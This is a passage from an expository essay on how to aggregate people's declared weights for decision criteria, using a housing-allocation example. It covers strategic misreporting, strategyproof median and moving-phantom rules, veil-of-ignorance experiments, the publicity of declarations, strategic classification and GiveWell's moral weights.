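Takaguchi and colleagues make a different case for personal settings, one that would hold even if people were selfish. Driverless cars could prevent most crashes, so getting people to use them may save more lives than choosing the best setting. About 77% of the British participants were likely to buy a car under at least one of three compulsory settings, but only 47% were if every car had to protect its occupants, and a similar share if every car had to save the most lives. If the cars prevent 90% of deaths and deaths fall in proportion to sales, 47% uptake would reduce every 100 deaths today to about 58. Uptake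 of 77% would reduce them to about 35, even if selfish settings made the remaining deaths involving driverless cars 50% more common. The estimate relies on what people said they would buy, and the advantage disappears once everyone uses a driverless car. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could start with personal settings and make one setting compulsory later.

### Where own weights work

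Scoring each person by their own weights is suitable when those weights don't affect anyone else's result. A housing office could let each applicant weight rent, size and distance from work, and use those weights to recommend which flats to apply for. Applicants would have no reason to exaggerate, since doing so would only get them worse advice. The same goes for a route planner or a shopping guide. The families in San Francisco could use their own weights to rank schools, but not to decide who gets the last place at a popular one.

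When flats are scarce, scoring applicants by their own weights either favours whoever has the highest single rating or leaves the leading applicants tied. It can still help an office explain a refusal. If T ranks behind X, Y and Z even under the weights most favourable to T, the office can tell T that no choice of weights would have put T first.

When someone's weights put other people at risk, those people have a claim to help set the weights, or at least to limit them. *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) explores one way to do this, using simulations in which a car learns a knob value that balances its passengers' preferences against social values. Someone must then decide how much the social values count, which makes the knob a shared formula again. People may then be able to get a better result by misreporting their weights.

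## Can people gain by declaring weights they do not hold?

People make a strategic declaration when they state weights they do not hold to get a better result. They can gain from this under most rules for combining weights. On the housing list, averaging the three groups' sincere weights gives Z the flat, with 59.3 points to X's 53.7. If group A declares 100 for need and nothing for waiting time or local ties, the average weights become 50 for need, 30 for waiting time and 20 for local ties. X, group A's favourite, then wins with 60.5 points to Z's 58.

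Once Group A has dropped local ties to zero, any weight on need above about 88.5% is enough. Group B can also get the flat for Y by putting all its weight on waiting time, which gives Y 61.3 and Z 58. Group C's favourite is already winning, so C has no reason to exaggerate while the others are sincere. But if A exaggerates, C can win the flat back for Z by putting all its weight on local ties, which gives Z 64.7 and X 52.3.

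If all three groups exaggerate, the averaged weights are equal and Z wins with 63.3. Z also gets the flat when everybody is sincere, but now the office doesn't learn the weights people actually hold. It publishes a formula in which local ties count as much as need, although the sincere average gives need 40 and ties 23.3, and it will use that formula on every later list.

### Where exaggeration leads

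The likely end point of this process is a Nash equilibrium, a set of declarations from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, work out the equilibrium for votes on a single number, such as the share of a budget that goes to one of two uses. They assume that preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal number and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction.

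With only two criteria, a formula is also a single number, because the weight on need fixes the weight on waiting time. If the housing groups drop local ties and keep their other weights in proportion, the ideal weight for need is about 78 for A, 60 for C and 22 for B. If all three declare their ideals, the average is 53.3. Group A wants a higher average, so it declares 100, and B wants a lower one, so it declares 0. Group C then has to declare 80 to bring the average to 60, its ideal. No group can now do better by changing its declaration, and all three, including C in the middle, have declared weights they don't hold.

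Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium result is unique. Everyone whose ideal is above it votes for the maximum, and everyone whose ideal is below it votes for the minimum. When n people have equal influence, the result is the median of their n ideals and the n − 1 fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. For the three groups, that is the median of 22, 33.3, 60, 66.7 and 78, which is 60.

In a large population with varied ideals, the weight on need settles at about the percentage of people who want it to be higher. If it settles at 50, someone whose ideal is 51 and someone whose ideal is 95 both declare 100. In equilibrium, the average therefore mostly reflects how many people want a higher weight rather than how strongly they feel, which averaging is supposed to take into account.

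Even when people exaggerate, averaging their declared weights can leave a minority better off than a majority vote would. Suppose 70% of people want need to decide everything and 30% want waiting time to decide everything. A majority vote would give waiting time no weight, while the average gives it 30%. This protection depends on how far apart the two sides are. If the 70% want weights of 55 for need and 45 for waiting time, and the 30% want 20 and 80, the sincere average for need is 44.5. The majority can exaggerate until the average reaches 55, and the minority then gains nothing from replacing the majority vote with an average. Renault and Trannoy show that a minority is sure to gain if its share of the influence exceeds the weight that the majority would give to the minority's criterion. The minority's 30% share exceeds that weight in the first example, where it is 0, but not in the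 second, where it is 45.

Some tax systems work by averaging. French companies must pay a training tax but can choose which institution or programme receives it, so the money is divided according to the average of the companies' choices, weighted by how much each pays. Spain and Italy let taxpayers direct a small, capped share of their income tax to the Catholic Church. Renault and Trannoy point out that such a cap can also stop a strategic minority from moving the result too far. On the housing list, a rule that nobody may put more than 75% on one criterion would stop A or B from winning the flat by exaggerating alone, and would still allow all three sincere declarations. But an office would need to know people's sincere weights to choose the cap, and a person who cared only about need could not say so.

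Puppe and Rollmann (2021) explain in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* that with three criteria, averaging can have several equilibria, and that in some of them another division of the points would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It is still true that if everyone has a different ideal, at most one person in an equilibrium gives points to every criterion. On the housing list, it is an equilibrium for each group to put all its points on its main criterion. No group can then change its declaration to bring the formula closer to its own weights or to replace Z with an applicant it likes better.

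In a large population, one person can barely move the average, so exaggerating is hardly worth the effort. Someone who does exaggerate can still gain slightly, however, and an organisation that advises hundreds of members to declare a weight of 100 for need can change the formula substantially.

### Medians and rankings can be gamed too

Rescaling the medians to total 100 weakens their resistance to extreme answers. With sincere declarations, the medians are 30, 20 and 10, which become weights of 50, 33.3 and 16.7, and X wins. If group C instead declares 0, 0 and 100, the median for need falls to 20. The median for ties stays at 10, but its rescaled weight rises to 20 because the medians now total 50 rather than 60. The new weights are 40, 40 and 20. Their total difference from C's own weights is 60 points, down from 66.7, and X drops to last place behind Y and Z, which tie at 58.

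Group C does even better with a smaller lie. If it moves eight points from need to ties and declares 22, 20 and 58, the rescaled weights are 42.3, 38.5 and 19.2, and Z wins with 57.7 to Y's 57.3.

People can sometimes gain by asking for less than they want of something. In an example from Puppe and Rollmann, five people's median allocations to three projects are 10, 10 and 60, which become 12.5, 12.5 and 75 when rescaled to total 100. One of the five wants 20, 20 and 60. By declaring 35, 35 and 30, this person lowers the third median to 30 and leaves the other two at 10. Rescaling then doubles all three medians, giving the 20, 20 and 60 the person wanted.

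The geometric mean is even easier to exploit, because a single zero weight removes a criterion. If Group A moves its 10 points from local ties to need, local ties drop out of the formula, X wins with 65.4, and Z falls from first place to last.

A group can still gain by declaring false weights if the office keeps each group's formula separate and combines the rankings by Borda count. With true weights, Z wins with 4 points to Y's 3 and X's 2. Group B ranks the applicants Y, Z, X. If it instead declares weights of 50 for need and 50 for waiting time, its formula ranks them Y, X, Z, and all three applicants tie on 3 points. If the office then draws lots, the winner's score under B's true weights averages 56.7, compared with 54 for Z.

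### What people do in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann tested whether people would find these openings. They recruited 120 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, and had them work in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the mean and half used the rescaled median. Participants played each set of ideals for five rounds knowing only their own ideal, and then for three rounds knowing everybody's.

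| | Mean | Rescaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere declarations | 6.2% | 19.0% |
| Average payoff per round | 33.3 | 39.3 |
| Efficient results, ideals private | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Efficient results, ideals known | 64.8% | 88.9% |

A result is efficient here if no other division would have been better for someone without being worse for someone else.

When declarations were averaged, people quickly learned to exaggerate. When they knew only their own ideals, about 21% of declarations were sincere in the first round and 2.3% in the fifth. These figures exclude one role in which sincerity was the equilibrium choice. Over the whole experiment, nearly half of the declarations were at or close to the extreme-voting equilibrium. A housing office asks for weights only once, so its applicants would have less chance to learn, but most participants were already insincere in the first round.

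The behaviour under the rescaled median is harder to explain. In two of the four sets of ideals, one participant could have obtained a perfect result by declaring the right false division, but nobody in that position found it. Nearly all the other participants could do no better than declare sincerely if everyone else did, yet only 19% of declarations were sincere. About 60% were best replies to sincere declarations by the others, which is possible because many people can change their declaration without moving any median, so a false declaration neither helps nor hurts them. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had been trying to irritate the others. When participants knew everyone's ideals, those whose declarations could decide the result were sincere 42% of the time, and the rest 19%.

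The higher payoffs under the median are a point in its favour, particularly as Puppe and Rollmann chose ideals for which both rules had the same predicted result. People may have earned less under the mean because it is easy to misjudge how far to exaggerate, and every misjudgment moves an average. Puppe and Rollmann warn that the size of the advantage depends on the ideals they picked. Their payments also fell steeply as soon as the result moved away from a person's ideal, and they rewarded closeness to a division, whereas someone on a housing list is waiting for a flat. The more useful finding for an office may be that even a rule that seldom rewards lying does not reliably record what people think.

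### Can an office detect strategic declarations?

The participants in Karlsruhe had to find profitable lies by themselves, but a computer can do this for them. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018) show how in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*. They start from an option's ranking range, the positions it can reach as the weights vary, and use a form of linear programming to find weights that produce a desired ranking. X, Y and Z can each finish anywhere from first to last, so strategic weights could help any of them. The applicant T, rated 45 on everything, could reach second place at best.

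Someone could also try to change other people's declarations. In *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2019) treat this as a problem of finding the cheapest revisions. If A persuaded C to move 15 points from ties to need, X would win 57.4 to 57.3 with A's own declaration unchanged.

Researchers have also studied manipulation of the pairwise comparisons used in AHP. Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, imagine a bribed expert who charges for each comparison changed. Their algorithms look for the fewest changes that lift one option above another while keeping the answers consistent enough to pass the usual check, and they often but not always succeed. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023), in *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, calculate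 the smallest change to a table of comparisons that makes two options tie. The larger this change, the harder the ranking is to manipulate. When two options are nearly tied, a very small change can reverse them. An office could use such a measure to find decisions that should be reviewed.

With three criteria, people can easily lie and still pass the consistency check. Suppose group A answers that need is 9 times as important as waiting time and 9 times as important as local ties, and that waiting time and local ties are equally important. These answers fit together perfectly, so the consistency ratio is zero. They give a weight of 81.8 to need and 9.1 to each of the other two. When the office combines these with B's and C's weights by the geometric mean, X beats Z by 58.9 to 58.7.

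*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Sasaki that, in group decisions with pairwise comparisons, there are very few situations in which everyone does best by answering truthfully, whatever the others do. The paper treats answers that are far from the group's or unusually inconsistent as warning signs, and proposes reducing the influence of experts who give them. Inconsistency is included on the theory that people find it hard to lie coherently when the questions come in random order and they have little time.

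In one example, six experts all put the same option first, and their combined priorities give it 36.9% and the runner-up 30.7%. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for the runner-up by giving the favourite extremely low marks. The runner-up now leads by 33.5% to 26.6%. Reducing the influence of outliers counteracts the newcomers because their answers are far from everyone else's.

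This reasoning assumes, as Kułakowski and colleagues state, that honest and competent experts should broadly agree, so an outlier is probably dishonest or incompetent. That may be fair when experts estimate the same facts, but declared weights express priorities, and a sincere minority is an outlier by definition. Suppose 90 people hold group B's weights and ten hold group A's. The average weights are 25, 65 and 10. If distance from the average is the sum of the differences across the three weights, each sincere member of the minority is 90 points away, while a member of the majority who falsely declares 100 for waiting time is only 70 points away. An office that reduced the influence of outliers would penalise the honest minority more heavily than the liar.

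Under the inconsistency test, people who find the questions confusing or haven't made up their minds would lose influence to people with a rehearsed answer. Ronald Yager's proposal, which both AHP papers mention, also risks penalising honest people. It would change the combination rule to penalise attempts at manipulation, but the office would have to recognise an attempt from the numbers alone, and someone who sincerely holds those weights can give exactly the same numbers.

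Another suggestion, ordered weighted averaging, avoids accusing anyone. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, it resisted strategic weights better than ordinary weighted averaging. It attaches weights to an applicant's highest rating, second-highest rating and so on, regardless of which criteria those ratings are for. That would defeat the purpose here, because nobody could then declare that need matters more than local ties.

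### The median for a single trade-off

An office could instead choose a strategyproof rule, under which nobody can ever do better by declaring weights they do not hold, given some assumption about what people want. For a single trade-off, such as need against waiting time, the plain median is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Hervé Moulin set out the general theory in 1980.

With ideals of 22, 60 and 78 for need, the median is 60. Group A, whose ideal is 78, would like a higher median, but declaring 100 leaves it at 60. A can move the median only by declaring less than 60, which lowers it. Group B, whose ideal is 22, would like a lower median but can move it only by declaring more than 60, which raises it. Group C already has its ideal. No group needs to know what the others have declared to see that it can't gain by declaring a false weight.

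Single-peaked preferences are a natural assumption for people who want the formula to resemble their own. But applicants and their neighbours may care only about who wins. With two criteria, the guarantee also holds for them if they judge each winner by the score under their own weights.

To see why, suppose someone would put a weight of p on need, and two formulas give it weights s and t, where s is less than t and t is no more than p. Call the winner under s "a" and the winner under t "b". Because scores are weighted sums, b's lead over a changes at a constant rate as the weight on need rises. The lead is zero or less at s, where a wins, and zero or more at t, where b wins. It therefore never falls as the weight rises, so it is still zero or more at p, and the person likes b at least as much as a. The same argument in reverse covers weights above p.

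Moving the formula towards someone's own weights thus never gives them a worse winner, and under the median a false declaration can only leave the formula unchanged or move it further from their weights. On the housing list without local ties, X wins when need gets more than about 52% of the weight, and Y wins when it gets less. The median is 60%, so X gets the flat, and B cannot change that by declaring a different weight.

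With three criteria, the argument still holds along any straight line that leads to a person's own weights. But a false declaration can move the formula's weights off that line, and then the person will not necessarily like the new winner less.

### Moving phantoms

For three or more criteria, a strategyproof rule needs a way to make medians add up to 100 without rescaling them. In 2019, Rupert Freeman and colleagues introduced a family of such rules called moving-phantom mechanisms. As *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) defines them, the office adds n + 1 invented votes, or phantoms, to the n real votes on each criterion. All the phantoms start at 0 and rise according to a schedule fixed in advance. At each moment, the office takes the median of the real and phantom votes for every criterion. It stops when the medians total 100 and uses them as the weights.

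How the rule behaves depends on the schedule by which the phantoms rise. In the version called independent markets, they rise together and stay equally spaced until they reach the maximum. With three groups there are four phantoms, at 0, x, 2x and 3x. On the housing list, the medians at x = 16.7 are 30, 20 and 16.7, which total only 66.7. They total 100 when x reaches 33.3.

| Criterion | Declared weights | Phantoms | Median of all seven |
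|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 20, 30, 70 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 33.3 |
| Waiting time | 20, 20, 70 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 33.3 |
| Local ties | 10, 10, 50 | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 33.3 |

The rule therefore gives equal weights, and Z wins. If A declares 100, 0 and 0, every median stays at 33.3, because each criterion still has two declared weights below a third and one above. The same is true if C declares 0, 0 and 100.

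All moving-phantom rules are strategyproof for people who want the total difference between the formula and their own weights to be as small as possible. A false declaration can shift the phantoms in someone's favour only by first moving some of the medians away from that person's weights. The shift then reduces the total difference by no more than the first move increased it.

With two criteria, independent markets gives sincere people the result they would have reached by exaggerating under the average, because it takes the median of their ideals and the same evenly spaced fractions that appear in Renault and Trannoy's equilibrium formula. On the housing list, the two results also match with three criteria, since universal exaggeration led to equal weights. Under independent markets, nobody has to work out how to exaggerate, and people who declare sincerely no longer lose out to people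 who don't.

Independent markets is also proportional. If 60% of people put all their weight on need and 40% put all of theirs on waiting time, the weights are 60 and 40. But its weights can depart from broad agreement. If one person declares 80, 20 and 0 and another declares 80, 0 and 20, the average is 80, 10 and 10, but independent markets gives 60, 20 and 20, which is further from both people's weights. An applicant rated 60, 0 and 0 would then lose to one rated 40, 60 and 60 by 36 to 48, although the first would win by 48 to 44 under either person's own weights.

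If the phantoms rise one after another instead, the result is the utilitarian rule, which minimises the total disagreement with everybody's weights. It would keep need at 80 in this example but give it all 100 in the 60–40 example. It is the only moving-phantom rule whose result can never be changed to suit someone better without suiting someone else worse, so an office has to choose between that property and proportionality.

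Later researchers, including Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, have measured how far strategyproof rules must differ from a fair result, usually defined as the average. On the housing list, equal weights differ from the sincere average by 20 points in total, and by 10 on local ties alone. In *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2024) found the moving-phantom rule with the best possible guarantee on how far any one item can end up from its average. For three items, the rule also has the best guarantee on the total difference.

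In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) show that strategyproof rules outside the family exist when there are more than two items. But they also prove that the known limits on fairness apply to every strategyproof rule that treats all people alike, treats all items alike and doesn't jump when declarations change slightly. An office that wants those properties has to accept some distance from the average.

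### When people care who wins

Moving-phantom rules stop people from gaining by declaring false weights if they want a formula close to their own, but few people on a housing list care mainly about that. Suppose a flat has two applicants, H, rated 70, 60 and 20, and J, rated 40, 50 and 70. With sincere declarations, the independent markets rule gives equal weights and J wins by 53.3 to 50. Group B prefers H, who scores 58 to J's 50 under the group's own weights of 20, 70 and 10. If the group declares 60, 30 and 10 instead, the rule produces weights of 50, 25 and 25, and H wins by 55 to 50.

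The new formula is further from B's weights than the old one (90 points in total rather than 73.3), so the rule's guarantee holds. But B still gained what it cares about, by putting points on A's criterion, where they could help defeat the local candidate, instead of on its own, where they could achieve nothing more.

With only two applicants, a majority vote would remove the temptation, because nobody can help their preferred applicant by voting for the other one. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, when people might rank the candidates in any order. If such a rule is strategyproof, it must either always choose one particular person's favourite or only ever choose between the same two candidates.

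The theorem applies in full to X, Y and Z, because each of their six possible orders results from some set of weights. It still applies when people declare weights rather than rankings, because if two declarations with the same ranking led to different winners, someone whose true weights led to the winner they liked less would gain by declaring the other weights. The theorem doesn't apply to the median with two criteria, because two criteria can't produce every order. If local ties are dropped as a criterion, for instance, no set of weights puts Z first.

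The office could remove any reason to lie by collecting everyone's weights, drawing one declaration at random and scoring the applicants with it. A declaration would matter only if it were drawn, and it would then decide the result alone. The drawback is that a random draw can rule out a compromise candidate. If V, every group's second choice, joined the list, V would never win, and X, Y and Z would each have a one-in-three chance. Yet all three groups would rather give V the flat than hold the draw. A scores V at 63.5 and values the draw at 59.2 on average, B's figures are 63.5 and 56.7, and C's are 57.5 and 53.2.

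Groups can also gain by declaring false weights when several flats are shared out among their formulas. Suppose A's formula fills one flat, B's then fills another, and both rank V first. If A knows this, it can declare weights that put X first and leave V to B, so that both of A's favourites get a flat.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the same conflict when a computer learns weights from the choices of people called labellers, as in the training of language models. They assume that each labeller values outcomes by a weighted sum of known features and can choose as if they held other weights. They prove that two recent methods designed for people with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care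 strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

The paper then uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that a strategyproof learning method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. The favoured labeller may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everybody. In the worst case, then, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare for k labellers. For three groups that is a third, and collecting more answers doesn't raise it. The loss on an ordinary list may be much smaller.

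Under their own proposal, people can still gain by lying, but only by a limited amount. The method estimates each labeller's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight on each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians within those margins. The limit on gains from lying is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller answers, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. If everyone is sincere, the result also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and answers grow, provided the number of answers grows fast enough relative to the number of labellers.

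These guarantees need the strong assumption that the available options include every combination of feature levels. The method can then settle each feature separately, much as the median settles a single trade-off. On a housing list, there would have to be an applicant with the highest need, the longest wait and the strongest local ties. Everyone would rank that person first, whatever their weights, so nobody would gain by declaring false ones.

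## Should weights be declared in advance and in public?

When people declare their weights is a separate choice from who sees them. A housing office could collect sealed declarations years before it has a flat to let, or read out named ones on the day it lets the flat. Declaring early makes people choose before they know which weights would favour them, and publishing the weights makes people justify their choice to others.

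### Choosing before knowing one's place

Suppose someone will turn out to be X, Y or Z on a future list, with an equal chance of each. One of the three gets the flat under every formula, so this person's chance is one in three, and slanting the weights can't improve it. The only reason left to prefer one formula to another is that the flat would do more good in some positions than in others.

In 1953, John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem supports averaging people's weights, proposed that an impartial judgement is the one a person would make with an equal chance of being anyone affected. He expected a rational person to choose whatever gives the best result on average. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* summarises this as not knowing their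 own status, race, gender, assets, abilities or psychological dispositions. They also don't know the odds of being in any position, and Rawls expected them to make the worst position as good as possible.

These answers differ when the person in greatest need isn't the one a flat would help most. Suppose a flat would cut X's need only from 95 to 85, because X's main problem is ill health, but would cut Y's from 40 to 10 and Z's from 50 to 10. Housing Z leaves the lowest average need, 48.3, compared with 51.7 for Y and 58.3 for X, so Harsanyi's reasoning supports weights that give Z the flat. Rawls's reasoning supports weights that give it to X, because the highest remaining need is then 85 instead of 95. People who don't know their own place can therefore still disagree about the weights.

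### Experiments with the veil

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman tested whether just imagining not knowing which affected person they would be changes people's choices. In one of their seven experiments, which Suttie describes in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019), a hospital could save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off oxygen. Half the participants first imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being that patient and a nine-in-ten chance of being a victim. When then asked what they would do if they were in charge, they chose to save the nine significantly more often than the other half did.

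In another experiment, Americans decided whether $200 should go to a charity that could cure one American of blindness or to one that could cure two Indians, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. According to *Want to be fair?* (Brancaccio and Shin, 2020), the veil group imagined having a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians. More of them gave to the Indian charity.

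The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's situations, and either might have caused the effect. To check, the researchers reversed the odds for some participants in a driverless-car dilemma, giving them a nine-in-ten chance of being the lone passenger rather than one of the nine pedestrians. These participants did the same kind of thinking but were less likely to approve of saving the nine, which suggests that the equal chance of being each person matters.

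People in these experiments only imagined their ignorance, but *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) studied some people who really didn't know their position. Participants played an online game in groups of four, harvesting trees from fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and expected a bonus that grew with their harvest. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the players in the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

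| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Instructions labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

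An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half the informed participants had chosen to help the worst-off, about 72% of the ignorant ones would have too. The larger studies give a better estimate of the effect's size because the first study's interval is very wide.

Huang's participants moved towards helping the greater number and Weidinger's towards helping the worst-off, but the results are compatible. In Huang's hospital dilemma somebody dies either way, so concern for the worst-off doesn't favour either option, and the only difference left is how many people die. Weidinger's tree game offered a choice between helping the worst-off player and increasing the group's total.

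The null result in study 5 is a reason for caution about collecting weights this way. Participants saw charts of who would get what, but no description in words of the principle behind them. The study was small and may have missed a real effect. Still, weights such as "70, 20, 10" are closer to a bare label than to a principle, so an office would be wise to ask people to say in words what their weights are meant to achieve.

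It is less clear why the veil works. In study 1, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where there were no other people to be fair to, which is another reason for some caution about the fairness explanation.

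Weidinger and colleagues also asked whether people stood by their choice once they knew their position. After the game, participants got a new position and chose an instruction for another round. In study 2, some people who had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off now stood to lose from it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Part of this gap probably reflects who was in each group. People who knew they had a poor field had a selfish reason to choose help for poor fields, and that reason disappeared when they moved. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their choice.

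### How much ignorance can an office create?

People on a housing list usually know roughly where they stand, so they have a considerable incentive to slant the formula, though a smaller one than if they knew exactly. Suppose a shelter resident thinks they have a 60% chance of being in X's position on the next list and a 20% chance each of being in Y's or Z's. Weights that pick X give the resident a 60% chance of the flat, and weights that pick Z give a 20% chance. The resident can therefore gain up to 40 percentage points by slanting the formula, compared with 100 for someone who knows they are X.

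A longer delay would hide more from some people than from others. A person's need can change within a month, but someone with family in the neighbourhood will probably still have family there in five years. Many members of group C aren't applicants and don't expect to be, so no delay would hide their position from them. The office could ask them to imagine being an applicant, as Huang's participants did, but those participants were giving away the researchers' money and had nothing of their own to lose.

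Weights fixed long in advance can also go out of date. A flood might create a kind of need that nobody had considered, and people may change their views, as some participants in the kidney experiments seem to have done within weeks. One compromise would be to let people revise their weights at any time but apply the revisions only to flats let at least a year later. Nobody could then change the formula for a list they had already seen, unless the list took more than a year to clear. But a formula that everyone had come to dislike would stay in force for a year.

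### Open or secret declarations?

If the office publishes every declaration and the rule for combining them, anyone can recompute the formula and check whether the office used the weights people declared. With only the formula, applicants can check their scores but have to trust the office about where the weights came from.

Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit made a different argument for openness in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), an article about elections. One vote hardly ever decides a large election, so voters have little practical reason to think carefully about how they vote. But most people want others to think well of them, so if votes are public they will want to vote in a way they can justify. Brennan and Pettit accept that secrecy may be necessary where bribery or intimidation is a serious danger.

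How well this carries over to weights depends on who is watching. A shelter resident who declares 100 for need may have to justify it to the neighbourhood, but probably cares more about the opinion of other shelter residents, who would benefit from the exaggeration. Publicity within a group could therefore increase the pressure to exaggerate in the group's favour. The effect of the veil of ignorance doesn't depend on an audience, since Weidinger's group promised participants that no other player would learn who had chosen the instruction.

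Secrecy protects people from pressure and makes their declarations hard to buy, because a buyer can't tell whether the seller declared the agreed weights. With named declarations, a hostel manager who wanted residents to put all their weight on need could check who had complied. The Kharkiv staff publish their weights where their managers can read them. Weights can also reveal private matters, such as an illness that led someone to suddenly put more weight on need.

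Making weights public also helps people work out how to gain by misstating their own. Group C could win the flat under the rescaled median by moving just eight points, but it would have to know the other groups' weights. In the Karlsruhe budget experiment, once participants could see one another's ideals, efficient results became rarer under the mean but more common under the rescaled median. The rounds with known ideals came last, so practice may explain some of the change. An office could hide people's weights from one another, at least for the first list, by keeping declarations sealed until everyone had made theirs.

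There are also several courses between naming everybody and publishing only the result.

| What the office publishes | Can outsiders recompute the formula? | Do people have to defend their weights? | Can a buyer check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named declarations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declarations without names | Yes | No | Only if the numbers are distinctive |
| Group averages | Only from the averages onwards | As a group | Rarely, if groups are large |
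| The final formula | No | No | No |

Even with names removed, an unusual set of weights can identify the person who declared it. If people divide 100 points among three criteria in whole numbers, there are 5,151 possible declarations, so a buyer could ask someone to declare 71, 16 and 13 and then look for that combination in the published list. If the office accepts only multiples of ten, there are 66 possible declarations, and in a group of a thousand, more than one person will choose most of them. This makes the weights coarser, but people's weights are rarely precise.

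Averages can also reveal what one person declared. If a group of 20 has an average weight of 60 on need, and the average rises to 61.9 when one person joins, the newcomer must have declared about 100. An office can avoid this by updating averages only after many people have joined. For a housing list, anonymous declarations in round numbers seem the best of these options for checking the formula without exposing anyone, though they remove the pressure to justify oneself that Brennan and Pettit wanted.

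### Changing the ratings to fit the formula

Publishing a formula encourages another kind of gaming, in which people change their own data or conduct rather than the weights. Under the average weights, Z beats Y by 59.3 to 56, and each point of local ties adds 0.233 to the total. If Y could raise their local ties rating from 30 to 45 by joining a neighbourhood club, Y would win with 59.5, even though nobody had declared a false weight and Y might not have lied.

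Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) model this in *Strategic Classification*. A decision-maker announces a rule f. A person whose original data are x then chooses the data y to present, so as to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the value of the decision to that person and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. People change their data only when doing so gets them a better decision for less than it is worth. The decision-maker, anticipating this, looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. Suppose an office wants a priority list of people who score at least 60, and a place on it is worth the effort of raising a score by up to five points. It should set the cutoff at 65, which people with an original score of 60 or more can reach and others can't.

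Later researchers studied who bears the burden of this solution. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that a stricter rule makes qualified people spend effort to get what they already deserved, and that this can be worst for groups who find it harder to change their data. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study rules that encourage people to make real improvements instead of cosmetic ones. Such rules make sense for job applicants, who could learn a skill, but a housing office doesn't want anyone to become needier.

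Hiding the formula is not a reliable remedy. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that decisions can become less accurate when people have to guess the rule. In the example above, an applicant with an original score of 62 who doesn't know to aim for 65 would miss out. A safer precaution is to put less weight on ratings that people can easily change. The office itself records waiting time, but it may have to take an applicant's word about local ties. Applicants who also declare weights can gain further by putting points on whichever rating they expect to be able to raise.

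### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, has tried several of these arrangements in real funding decisions. It directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*. To compare programmes that save lives with those that raise incomes, it uses "moral weights". Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a weight of 1, and the weights for other outcomes are multiples of that.

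For several years, GiveWell took its weights from its staff. 80,000 Hours' *Reflections from a GiveWell employee* (2016) describes a large spreadsheet in which every staff member gave figures and justifications, followed by a yearly meeting to work out what they really disagreed about. GiveWell (2020) explains that it calculated each charity's cost-effectiveness under each person's weights and used the median result.

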